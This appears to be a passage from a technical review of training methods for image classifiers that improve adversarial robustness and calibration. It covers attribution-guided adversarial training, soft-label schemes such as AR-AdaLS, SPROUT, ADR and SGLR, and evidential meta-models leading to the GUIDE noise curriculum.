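Sarkar and colleagues turned the observation into a two-phase training method. It needs a teacher network that has already gone through adversarial training on the same dataset. The student, a new network of similar design, trains only on clean images.

In the first phase, which lasts for 100 passes through the data, the student learns to classify images and to reproduce the teacher's maps. Each map shows how the true class's score responds to each pixel. The student's loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy. One is the squared difference between the two networks' maps for the same image. The other comes from a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell teacher maps from student maps while the student learns to make them harder to tell apart.

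The second phase focuses on the pixels an attacker would use, which can be identified from the gradient of the loss. Sarkar and colleagues keep the top $k$% of the teacher's scores, set the rest to zero, and train the student's loss gradient to match the result, again with a squared difference and a discriminator. They keep the first phase's terms in the loss to preserve what the student learned about the object as a whole. They start at $k=90$ and lower $k$ by 10 after every 15 training passes until it reaches 50.

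An attacker can still change any pixel, but the training tries to limit the effect of changes outside the permitted set, so that only the most distinctive parts of the object are worth attacking. The curriculum orders the pixels allowed to influence the prediction and never shows the student a more heavily perturbed image.

All tests used an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The student classified 59.59% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20-step PGD and 58.04% under 100-step PGD. The strongest test was AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients. The student scored 54.71% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for standard adversarial training and 54.04% for the best earlier method in the comparison, which used a slightly larger network.

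AutoAttack matters here because shaping gradients, like the rounding in Cai and colleagues' method, can hide a weakness without removing it. JARN, an earlier defence that trained a network's gradients to resemble the image, scored 67.20% under FGSM, 15.50% under 20-step PGD and 0.26% under AutoAttack. Sarkar and colleagues' method evidently avoids this failure on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack they report on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) and TinyImageNet (200 classes) is 20-step PGD. The student scored 28.32% on CIFAR-100, against 23.50% for standard adversarial training, and 18.38% on TinyImageNet, against 6.81% for a slightly larger network trained with the standard method.

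They also tested the ordering directly by running the second phase with $k$ fixed at the value that worked best, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 70 for CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (the teacher) | 87.2 | 45.9 | 60.4 | 23.5 |
| First phase only | 88.7 | 47.0 | 62.4 | 22.8 |
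| Both phases, fixed $k$ | 89.5 | 57.9 | 68.6 | 27.5 |
| Both phases, shrinking $k$ | 90.6 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 28.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the second phase adds 12.6 points under PGD. A fixed $k$ adds 10.9 points, and shrinking $k$ step by step adds the other 1.7. On CIFAR-100, a fixed $k$ adds 4.7 points and shrinking it adds 0.8. Shrinking $k$ therefore accounts for roughly a seventh of the second phase's benefit.

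Even that share is uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues kept the other settings the same for the fixed-$k$ runs. If that means each fixed-$k$ run had 15 passes in total, while the shrinking version had 15 at each value of $k$, the shrinking version also had more training. The comparison also doesn't include a second phase with $k$ fixed at 100, which would show how much of the larger gain comes from restricting the pixels and how much from training the loss gradient to match any clean map.

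Training the student on CIFAR-10 took 6 hours, compared with 30 for adversarial training, but the teacher has to go through adversarial training first.

### Maps without a schedule

Later methods kept the maps and mostly dropped the ordering over time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART) in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They first divided CIFAR-10 images into quarters and trained networks with a perturbation budget of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three. Moving the smaller budget from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78.00% and accuracy under PGD from 46.75% to 47.69%. The total budget was the same in both cases, so its location affected accuracy.

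PART uses Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer, to choose which pixels to perturb more. During training, pixels in the highlighted regions keep the full perturbation budget of 8/255, and the rest get 7/255. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.58% to 83.42%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.63% to 41.74%, less than the variation between runs. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose by 2.1 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2.

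PART thus mostly improves accuracy on clean images, and the map may not account for all of that gain. Reducing the budget for any pixels weakens the training attack, which usually raises clean accuracy. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues reduced the smaller budget further, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell slightly. Their ablations do not test the reduced budget on the same number of randomly chosen pixels, a comparison that would show what the map contributes.

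Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use a map to find pixels that the network ought to ignore. Their map comes from LIME, which hides parts of an image many times, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model whose coefficients become the scores. They flag a pixel as spurious on any of three grounds:

- It has a high LIME score, but a separate reference network, a well-trained ResNet-50, does not treat it as important.
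- The output is very sensitive to small changes in it, again without support from the reference network.
- Its LIME score varies a lot when the image changes slightly.

One method sets the pixels flagged by attribution maps to zero, penalises the network's sensitivity to them, adds FGSM examples to the training data, retrains the network, and then computes new maps. The cycle repeats until the results settle, but it has no planned progression from easy to hard.

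On CIFAR-10, the refined network scored 71.41% under PGD with a budget of 0.01, versus 44.06% for the baseline. That budget is about a third of the 8/255 used in the other studies, and FGSM and PGD are the only gradient attacks reported. The 27-point gain cannot be credited to LIME alone, because the refined network also trained on adversarial examples, which improve robustness even without an attribution map.

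*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConjMask, which obscures the pixels that matter most. The "uncertainty" in the title refers to an analogy with the uncertainty relation in quantum physics, not to a classifier reporting doubt. ConjMask fine-tunes a network already trained on clean images, and perturbs only images that the network misclassifies or predicts with less than 20% confidence. For each colour channel, it multiplies every pixel's normalised value by the normalised gradient of the loss at that pixel and selects the $k$ pixels with the largest absolute products. It then blends these pixels with random values that follow CIFAR-10's colour statistics.

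ConjMask shows the difference from an uncertainty curriculum most clearly. It corrupts influential pixels, as such a curriculum might, but trains the network to give the corrupted image its full one-hot label. It treats low confidence as a reason to intervene, never as a training target.

As with CCAT, the measured robustness depended heavily on the attack's objective. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with ConjMask classified 77.55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.14% for TRADES, the adversarial training method in the CCAT comparison. APGD-DLR, an attack with the same budget that uses differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, reduced ConjMask's accuracy to 1.28%. Perturbations that caused misclassification therefore existed for almost every image, but PGD failed to find most of them.

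Adding a further penalty on the spread of the logits and a term that compares outputs on different versions of an image raised accuracy under APGD-DLR to 43.29%, but lowered accuracy under APGD-CE, the corresponding cross-entropy attack, from 77.02% to 36.92%. An attacker can choose the more effective attack, so this version is still weaker than TRADES, whose lowest accuracy across the same attacks was 42.27%. Zhang and colleagues present ConjMask as a test of their theory and do not claim it is a general defence.

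### When the map picks the wrong pixels

All these methods assume that the map identifies the pixels that matter. Sarkar and colleagues showed how much depends on this by replacing the CIFAR-10 teacher with one that had gone through adversarial training on TinyImageNet and then ordinary training on CIFAR-10. With everything else unchanged, the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 59.59% to 46.60%, close to that of standard adversarial training. The teacher's quality therefore affected accuracy by 13 points, compared with less than two for the shrinking schedule.

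The same problem arises within a single run of PART, because PART takes its maps from the network it is training. Zhang and colleagues use ordinary adversarial training for the first 20 of 80 passes, since an untrained network may highlight the wrong regions. They also report that replacing Grad-CAM with two related methods hardly changes the results. This is weak evidence that the maps are good, because all three methods build heatmaps in a similar way and could share errors.

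Grad-CAM was not among the methods that Santos and colleagues judged reliable in their tests. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), which compares several maps as guides for training, reports that Grad-CAM produces diffuse regions and may highlight the background. Perturbing images according to such a map could mislead training, and this kind of guidance helped only when the map was faithful to the model.

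Making maps more stable would not be enough either. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a map can stay the same under perturbation and still highlight a misleading region. Using a reference network, as Wang and colleagues do, shifts the problem to that network, because a well-trained ResNet-50 can rely on backgrounds too.

An attack can also succeed when a good map limits which pixels it may change. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes PGD attacks that could change only the 5% of pixels ranked highest by an attribution map. The targets were 100 ImageNet photographs that two vision transformers, a more recent type of image network, had classified correctly. With a budget of 8/255 and the paper's own maps, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of the images for one network and 56.5% for the other. No competing map gave a lower success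 rate. Limiting the number of pixels offers little protection when the permitted set contains those to which the network is most sensitive. Sarkar and colleagues' reasoning that fewer useful pixels mean a weaker attack therefore depends on what the student learns from the restriction.

Which pixels are the right ones to perturb depends on whether a method aims to teach accurate classification or uncertainty. Suppose a classifier recognises ships mainly by the water around them, so its map highlights the water. Training on that map to improve accuracy would reinforce the mistake. The same map may be useful for teaching the classifier when it is likely to fail, because corrupting the water will make it err, and its confidence should therefore fall even though a person can still see the ship.

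An uncertainty curriculum needs a map that is faithful to the classifier, whether or not it highlights the object. GUIDE ranks pixels by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output score back through the layers of the classifier whose uncertainty estimates GUIDE is meant to improve. If the map were unfaithful, GUIDE would corrupt pixels that the classifier barely uses and then train it to express uncertainty about predictions that are still correct.

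## Soft targets set by the model or the corruption, 2021–2024

An attribution map can determine which pixels to corrupt, but the corrupted image still needs a label. CCAT computes the label from the size of the attack. Later methods base it on how much of the picture remains, on how easily an attack changes the network's answer, or on the network's own predictions. Most of them are meant to improve accuracy on clean or attacked images, and only some of the studies measured calibration.

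### Full confidence in a damaged picture

In standard adversarial training, an attacked image keeps the one-hot label of the clean one. An image of a truck that has been perturbed to look somewhat like a car is still labelled 100% truck. *Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this mismatch as label noise. A network can fit such labels only by memorising individual training images.

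They connect this memorisation to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its test accuracy under 20-step PGD peaked at 50.7% and ended at 41.4%. Accuracy on clean test images rose from 80.7% to 82.4% between the same two points, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Stopping early avoids the decline, but accuracy on attacked images and accuracy on clean images often peak at different times.

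Part of the evidence for the noise explanation is indirect. In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss shrinks toward zero as the network fits its data. In adversarial training, it starts to grow after the first cut in the learning rate, just as the gap between training and test accuracy opens. Researchers had already seen the same growth in ordinary training on wrongly labelled data. In a more direct test, Yu and colleagues kept the attack the same but moved 20% of each label to a uniform distribution, which raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.2% to 44.6%. Accuracy had peaked at 48.4% earlier in training, so softer labels reduced the overfitting but did not eliminate it.

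One-hot labels also train networks toward a certainty that robust networks don't show. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was confident even on CIFAR-100 photographs, most of which show classes it had never learned. The adversarially trained network was much less confident on those photographs and on its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues concluded that labels should allow for this uncertainty.

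### How soft, and toward which classes

Nearly all the labels in this section fit one formula:

$$\tilde y=(1-s)\,\text{one-hot}(y)+s\,q$$

The softness $s$ is the share of probability removed from the one-hot label, and $q$ is the distribution used to spread that share over the classes. If $q$ is uniform over $K$ classes, the true class has probability $1-s(1-1/K)$.

Ordinary label smoothing uses a constant $s$ and a uniform $q$. With ten classes and $s=0.1$, the target probability for the true class is 91%, however degraded the image is. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) says this encourages a model to be less confident on all samples. That can correct a network's average overconfidence, but it doesn't train the network to be less confident on unreadable images than on readable ones. CCAT keeps the uniform $q$ and raises $s$ with the size of the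 attack.

### Softness from the amount of picture left

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, applied the same idea to cropping. Networks usually train on slightly shifted copies of each image, with the part that moves out of the frame replaced by black. Larger shifts give more variety, but with one-hot labels they can demand full confidence in a picture that is mostly black. Soft Augmentation sets the softness from the visible share of the image, $v$:

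$$s=(1-v)^k,\qquad v=\frac{(32-|t_x|)(32-|t_y|)}{32^2}$$

Here $t_x$ and $t_y$ are the horizontal and vertical shifts of a 32-by-32 image, and Liu and colleagues set $k=2$ for crops. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 99% when 10% of the image is lost, 78% when half is lost, and 27% when 90% is lost.

CCAT's curve has nearly the opposite shape and drops most steeply for the smallest attacks, which can fool a network without hiding anything from a person. Liu and colleagues modelled their curve on an experiment in which people still recognised objects well with about half of each one covered, but their accuracy fell quickly to chance as more was covered.

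Soft Augmentation also multiplies each image's loss by the target probability of the true class, so that heavily cropped images count less. On CIFAR-100, soft targets alone cut a ResNet-18's error by about 2 points from 20.80%, and adding the weights increased the reduction to 2.5 points. The weights are a drawback for teaching uncertainty because they weaken the training signal on the images where the model should be least certain.

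Softening the labels accounted for most of the gain. Changing the crops without softening the labels lowered the error by only about 0.4 points, and drawing the shifts evenly from a wide range raised it by 2.19 points. The rule also worked for random noise, with $k=1$, where the error was 20.68% with one-hot labels and 19.20% with soft labels.

Calibration improved as well. The expected calibration error of a ResNet-50 fell from 5.11% to 3.17% on ImageNet and from 9.91% to 3.24% on ImageNet-V2, a later test set with the same classes. On test images with 80% of their area covered by square patches, combining Liu and colleagues' method with a standard set of other image changes raised accuracy from 3.42% to 18.98%. They measured calibration only on uncovered images, so these results do not directly show that confidence falls as more of an image is covered. They did not test adversarial attacks.

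The schedule hardly changes over time. For CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues almost switched off the crops in about the last 20 epochs, so training moved from hard images to easy ones. This helped marginally, but it slightly hurt results on CIFAR-10.

### Softness from the individual example

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found the smallest $L_2$ perturbation that changed the network's answer on each test image, then sorted the images by that distance into ten equal groups. On the unperturbed images, accuracy and confidence were both lower in the groups that were easiest to attack, but accuracy dropped further, so overconfidence was concentrated in images close to the border between classes. The pattern held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although the most easily attacked ImageNet images were relatively well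 calibrated.

Their method, AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing), sorts the training images into ten such groups and gives each group $r$ its own softness $s_r$, with a uniform $q$. All groups start with one-hot labels. After each pass through the data, the method compares confidence with accuracy on the matching group of validation images and adjusts the true class's target $p_r$:

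$$p_r\leftarrow p_r-\alpha\,(\text{confidence}_r-\text{accuracy}_r)$$

If confidence is 90% and accuracy is 80% in the most easily attacked group, the step size of 0.005 that Qin and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 lowers the target by 0.05 percentage points per pass. Over 200 passes with the same gap, the target would fall from 100% to 90%. If accuracy exceeds confidence, the target rises again, up to 100%. None of the strength-based rules corrects its target this way.

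The attack only sorts the images, and the network trains on clean ones. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percent, of Wide ResNets on clean test images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Label smoothing, best constant | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| One adaptive softness for all images | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| CCAT | 2.37 | 7.95 |

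Adapting the softness of the labels helped little unless the method also separated images by how easy they were to attack. This separation mattered more on corrupted images. Across 19 kinds of corruption applied to CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet-29 had an average calibration error of 16.7% with one-hot labels, 10.1% with label smoothing, 9.6% with a single adaptive softness for all images, and 6.4% with AR-AdaLS, which separates them. The network had not trained on any of these corruptions, so the result is evidence that example-based labels can improve calibration on unfamiliar corruptions.

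AR-AdaLS had a small advantage on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant after training, had an error of 14.0%. AR-AdaLS had an error of 14.2% when it sorted the images once in advance and 13.2% when it repeated the attacks during training, which takes far more computation.

CCAT's poor results in the first table are a reminder that rejecting attacks doesn't guarantee good calibration on normal images. It did poorly even though Qin and colleagues trained it with a smaller attack budget, 0.01, because that gave better calibration. They report no accuracy under attack for AR-AdaLS, so the comparison covers only part of what CCAT is designed to do.

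A classifier's confidence is easier to obtain as a measure of difficulty. *Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing* (2022) trains a first classifier on tissue images with ordinary labels, then uses its confidence on each image to set how soft the label should be for a new classifier. Three of the four formulas tried for converting confidence into softness cut the calibration error from 8.9% to between 3.2% and 3.6%, but the fourth cut it only to 8.4%, so the benefit can depend heavily on the formula. Qin and colleagues decided against sorting by confidence because their networks were close to 100% confident on nearly every training image.

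*Confidence-Aware Calibration and Scoring Functions for Curriculum Learning* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) also changes $q$. Networks and people both confuse some classes more often than others, so spreading the removed probability evenly is unrealistic. One version of the smoothing uses a model's confidence, and the other uses people's confidence. The same scores order the training images, with high-confidence images counted as easy. Ao and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration. Their method is a curriculum in the strict sense, but it orders images by their natural difficulty and doesn't progressively corrupt them.

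### Softness that the network learns or supplies

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, let training find the label distribution. Their method, SPROUT, draws each label from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter per class, and a class's average share is its parameter divided by the total of all the parameters. SPROUT draws

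$$\tilde y\sim\text{Dirichlet}\big((1-\alpha)\,\text{one-hot}(y)+\alpha\beta\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a list of $K$ numbers shared by all images and $\alpha=0.01$. If every entry of $\beta$ is 1 and there are ten classes, the true class gets 92% on average. At each training step the network's weights move to lower the loss and $\beta$ moves to raise it, so the labels drift toward whatever the current network finds hardest. The paper's printed algorithm swaps the two weights, which would make the labels almost uniform. Its remark that a large $\alpha$ makes labels too uncertain fits the formula above.

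All images share $\beta$, so the labels don't reflect how similar one class is to another. On CIFAR-10, the learned values were relatively high for vehicles and low for several animals. The label for a cat image therefore assigned more of the probability not given to the cat class to trucks than to dogs.

SPROUT adds Gaussian noise to the training images and blends pairs of images and their labels (mixup). It needs no attack during training. Ten training passes with a VGG-16 network took 272 seconds, compared with 1,327 for adversarial training. Under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.03, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.93% with SPROUT and 36.29% with adversarial training.

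The results for the separate parts cast doubt on that lead. With the learned labels alone, accuracy was 29.64% under 20 steps of PGD and 9.77% under 100, so the shorter attack had missed many damaging perturbations. Adding Gaussian noise raised these figures to 55.27% and 53.79%, with a much smaller gap between them. Noise and mixup without the learned labels reached 40.29% under 100 steps, which is above adversarial training. Cheng and colleagues also tried more steps, random restarts and a different attack loss, but they did not test against the stronger AutoAttack or report calibration.

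Wu and colleagues take the softness from a teacher, as in the map-matching method of Sarkar and colleagues, but their teacher is a running average of the student's own weights. Their method, ADR (annealing self-distillation rectification), divides the teacher's logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax, and a higher temperature gives a flatter distribution. That distribution is $q$. The softness for image $i$ is

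$$s_i=\lambda-\big(q_{\text{top}}-q_y\big)$$

clipped to stay between 0 and 1, where $q_{\text{top}}$ is the teacher's highest probability and $q_y$ its probability for the true class. When the teacher is right, the bracket is zero and $s_i=\lambda$. When it is wrong, the label relies on it less.

If $\lambda=0.95$ and the teacher gives a truck photograph 55% car and 30% truck, the softness drops to 0.70 and the label becomes 51% truck and 39% car. The true class always has the highest probability in the label. If the teacher's probability for a wrong class exceeds its probability for the true class by $g$, the true class leads that class in the label by $(1-\lambda)(1+g)+g^2$, which is positive for any $\lambda$ below 1. When clipping sets the softness to zero, the label is one-hot.

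During training on CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the teacher becomes more reliable, and $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 2, which sharpens the teacher's distribution. Wu and colleagues found that this annealing improved robustness compared with fixed values. ADR's targets change over time, but they don't depend on the size of the attack, because the teacher receives the unperturbed image.

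ADR raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.81% to 50.38% and final accuracy from 43.19% to 47.18%. Part of that gain does not require soft labels, since keeping one-hot labels and using the averaged weights as the classifier gave 49.93%. Combining averaging with ADR gave 50.85%. Although calibration motivated the method, the main experiments measure accuracy and not calibration error.

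Yu and colleagues' own method, self-guided label refinement (SGLR), keeps $s$ constant and lets $q$ change. It mixes the network's current prediction on the clean image $x$ with its prediction on the attacked image $x'$, and averages the result over training:

$$q_t=\alpha\,q_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\big[\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')\big]$$

Averaging in older predictions makes the label more stable and also less confident. Yu and colleagues observed that as adversarial training goes on, confidence rises on wrong predictions as well as right ones, so older predictions are less overconfident.

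SGLR nearly removed robust overfitting. The drop from best to final accuracy under PGD shrank from 9.3 points to 0.5, and final AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 40.2% to 50.2%. An earlier method that also averages a network's past predictions reached 49.6% in the same comparison, so most of the gain seems to come from the averaged predictions rather than SGLR's particular way of mixing them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their network is still not well calibrated, so labels that prevent memorisation evidently don't guarantee that confidence matches accuracy.

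The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with the baseline first in each pair and all results in percent. Calibration errors are for clean images. Accuracy under attack is the final AutoAttack figure, except for SPROUT, where it is the 100-step PGD figure. The baselines differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Method | What sets the softness | Changes during training? | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack |
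|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | A constant | No | 2.5 → 1.1 | 40.2 → 44.6 |
| Soft Augmentation | Share of the picture left | No | 2.2 → 0.6, with other image changes added | – |
| AR-AdaLS | How easily an attack succeeds, and validation results | Yes | 2.5 → 0.6 | – |
| Ao and colleagues | Model or human confidence | The order of the images does | – | – |
| SPROUT | A learned list shared by all images | Yes | – | 36.3 → 58.9 |
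| ADR | Average of the network's past weights | Yes | – | 43.2 → 47.2 |
| SGLR | Average of the network's past predictions | Yes | – | 40.2 → 50.2 |

Only plain label smoothing has figures in both of the last two columns, and its two results come from different studies with different kinds of training.

### One cropped truck under two rules

When half of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck is shifted out of the frame, Soft Augmentation gives $s=0.5^2=0.25$. This sets the target for truck at $1-0.25\times0.9\approx78\%$ and the target for each other class at 2.5%.

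SGLR's formula was made for attacked images, but it applies to any altered one. Let $s=0.2$, give the intact and cropped versions equal weight, and ignore the averaging over time. Suppose the network gives the intact photograph 80% truck. The target now depends on what the network makes of the remaining half:

| What remains in the frame | Network's answer on the crop | Soft Augmentation's target for truck | SGLR's target for truck |
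|---|---|---|---|
| The whole truck, without the empty road beside it | Truck, 80% | 78% | 96% |
| The cab, which could belong to a car | Car, 70%; truck, 20% | 78% | 90% |
| Only the road | Truck, 99% | 78% | 98% |

The strength-based target is the same in all three rows because it depends only on how much of the picture is gone, not on whether the rest is readable. It is too low for the whole truck and much too high for the empty road. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that a mostly hidden tiger may still be recognisable from its stripes, while a mostly hidden cloak can look like almost any other clothing. GUIDE's target also depends on the level of corruption, so it may have the same weakness.

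The model-based target correctly separates the whole truck from the ambiguous cab. It fails on the empty road, where it assigns 98% to "truck" because the network has learned to associate roads with trucks. Since the target comes from the network's own confidence, training on it reinforces the error. ADR's correction for a mistaken teacher doesn't catch this case either, because the teacher's predicted class matches the label.

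SGLR's small $s$ limits the damage from a bad prediction, but it also limits how much uncertainty the label can represent. With $s=0.2$, the true class never gets less than 80%. Raising $s$ to 0.8 cut accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 69.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.9% to 48.3%. SGLR therefore cannot produce a target near 10%, which CCAT uses at the edge of its budget, at any setting that works well.

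AR-AdaLS is partly protected against such circular errors because its update compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on images held out from training. But the comparison is an average over a tenth of the validation set, so it would reveal the problem with the empty road only if many images in the same group shared it.

### Too little confidence

Training models to express uncertainty can also make their predictions underconfident. Qin and colleagues saw this when they averaged the predictions of several networks. Averaging usually raises accuracy and lowers confidence, because the networks' predictions differ. That corrects overconfident networks, but when the networks were already well calibrated by AR-AdaLS, their averaged prediction was underconfident on clean images. Qin and colleagues fixed this by computing the label updates from the averaged prediction, which kept the group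 as a whole calibrated. The change lowered the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 5.5% to 4.4%.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) looks for underconfidence in single networks. Its attack uses a clear input and a random noise map to produce inverse adversarial examples, inputs on which the network is less confident than it should be. The paper gives the example of a self-driving system that reacts late to a road sign on an expressway because its classifier is underconfident. Under a rejection threshold, the same underconfidence would send a readable sign to a human.

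The remedy, inverse adversarial training, adds these examples to the training data to make the network more confident on them. CCAT, by contrast, trains the network to be less confident on its perturbed images. A method that combined both would have to decide whether low confidence is justified for each perturbed image, and neither the size of the perturbation nor the network's own confidence is a reliable guide.

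## GUIDE, a noise curriculum for an add-on model, step by step, 2025

GUIDE uses both of those guides. Its soft targets depend on how much of the image has been replaced by noise and how much probability the classifier still gives the true class. Barker and colleagues at the University of York released the method as a preprint in September 2025. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) presented the peer-reviewed version, *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. Its abstract describes the same design, but the formulas and settings below come from the preprint.

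Unlike CCAT and the soft-label methods, which train the classifier itself, GUIDE leaves an already trained classifier (the base model) unchanged and trains a small second model (the meta-model). The meta-model takes the base model's internal features as input and outputs its own class probabilities and uncertainty. Two earlier ideas make this possible: an output that separates a prediction from the amount of evidence behind it, and an add-on model that produces such an output.

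### Probabilities with an amount of evidence

A classifier may give two classes 50% each because the input contains evidence for both or because it contains evidence for neither, and the softmax probabilities are the same in either case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) illustrates this with a model that rates restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The model should give 50–50 to a review that mixes praise and complaint, because the evidence conflicts, and also to the sentence "Deep learning is data hungry", because it contains no evidence about a restaurant.

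Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, separated the two by having the network output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the same kind of distribution from which SPROUT draws its labels. The network computes a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, and then

$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

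Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $u$ is the uncertainty, which is 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) expresses $p_k$ as the sum of the belief $e_k/S$ in class $k$ and an equal share $u/K$ of the uncertainty.

For the mixed review, parameters of $(50,50)$ give an uncertainty of 0.02. For the irrelevant sentence, $(1,1)$ gives the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 1. With ten digits, 90 units of evidence for a 3 give that class a probability of 91%, and the overall uncertainty is 0.1. If the same 90 units are split evenly between 3 and 8, each gets 46% and the uncertainty is still 0.1. Barker and colleagues call $S$ the total evidence, and this report does the same from here on. Under this definition, a model with no evidence for any class has a total evidence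 of $K$.

GUIDE's main tests rank inputs by mutual information, which is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of predictions drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. Draws from $(1,1)$ include lopsided predictions such as 90–10 and 20–80, which are much sharper than their 50–50 average, so the mutual information is 0.19. Draws from $(50,50)$ all lie near 50–50, so the mutual information is 0.005. Mutual information therefore mostly measures missing evidence rather than conflicting evidence.

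### A second model that reads the first

Sensoy and colleagues' approach needs a network trained to output evidence, which most existing classifiers are not. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022) adds this ability to a trained classifier by attaching small linear layers to several of its intermediate layers, in practice fewer than five. Each attached layer compresses one intermediate layer's features to a short list of numbers. A final linear layer combines the lists into one number per class, and the exponentials of these numbers are the Dirichlet parameters.

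GUIDE uses several layers because early ones respond to simple features and later ones to more complex features, and an unfamiliar image is unlikely to resemble the training images at every level. A meta-model for a CIFAR-10 classifier detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 100.0%, compared with 90.6% for one that read only the last layer. The meta-model is also small enough to need little data. With a tenth of the training images, its AUROC was still 99.9%.

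For an image with label $y$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\psi(S)-\psi(\alpha_y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs, so the first two terms approximate the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the output is from a Dirichlet distribution with no evidence, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages evidence. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) gives a loss with the same two parts for the original evidential networks.

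Two methods from 2026 also add evidential uncertainty estimates to a trained network. Bala, Chauhan and Sethi (2026), in *Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Uncertainty Quantification (Student Abstract)*, use a meta-model of about 0.8 million parameters that again combines the outputs of several layers. *Evidential Transformation Network* rescales and shifts the base model's logits by amounts that depend on the input, and treats the results as Dirichlet parameters. This design is simpler, but it works from the logits, and Shen and colleagues' comparison suggests that earlier layers contain information about unfamiliar images that is lost by the end of the network.

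### How overconfidence passes to the meta-model

Shen and colleagues trained their meta-model on the base model's training images with their correct labels. Up to a constant, the loss for one image equals $\lambda$ times the divergence from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha_y=1+1/\lambda$ and every other parameter at 1. The ideal total evidence is therefore $K+1/\lambda$, or 20 with ten classes and $\lambda=0.1$. This total is the same for easy and hard images, so no training image teaches the meta-model to output a lower one.

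The evidence for an unfamiliar image then depends on how the meta-model extrapolates from the base model's features. If a shoe produces features like those of a 7, the meta-model finds strong evidence for a 7. The exponential amplifies the effect, because adding 2 to one of the final numbers multiplies the corresponding parameter by 7.4. Adversarial examples are harder, because the attack changes the image until the base model's late features lead to a wrong class, and the meta-model has learned to treat such features as good evidence for that class.

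Shen and colleagues noticed a related problem with the usual practice of stopping training when the loss on validation images starts to rise, which could leave the meta-model overconfident. They instead made noisy copies of the validation images and stopped when the uncertainty scores best separated the copies from the originals. The meta-model never trained on the noisy copies. The stopping rule helped even without a Dirichlet output. When they retrained only the base model's last layer with cross-entropy and used this rule, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 86.4% to 93.0%.

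Barker and colleagues argue that add-on models trained on clean images are brittle and often assign unwarranted confidence to unfamiliar or attacked inputs, so they add images to the training data for which the model should output low evidence. Training on clean images does not always make a model overconfident, however. In Shen and colleagues' own tests, their meta-model for MNIST separated photographs of clothing from digits with an AUROC of 99.6%, although the base model had already reached 97.8%.

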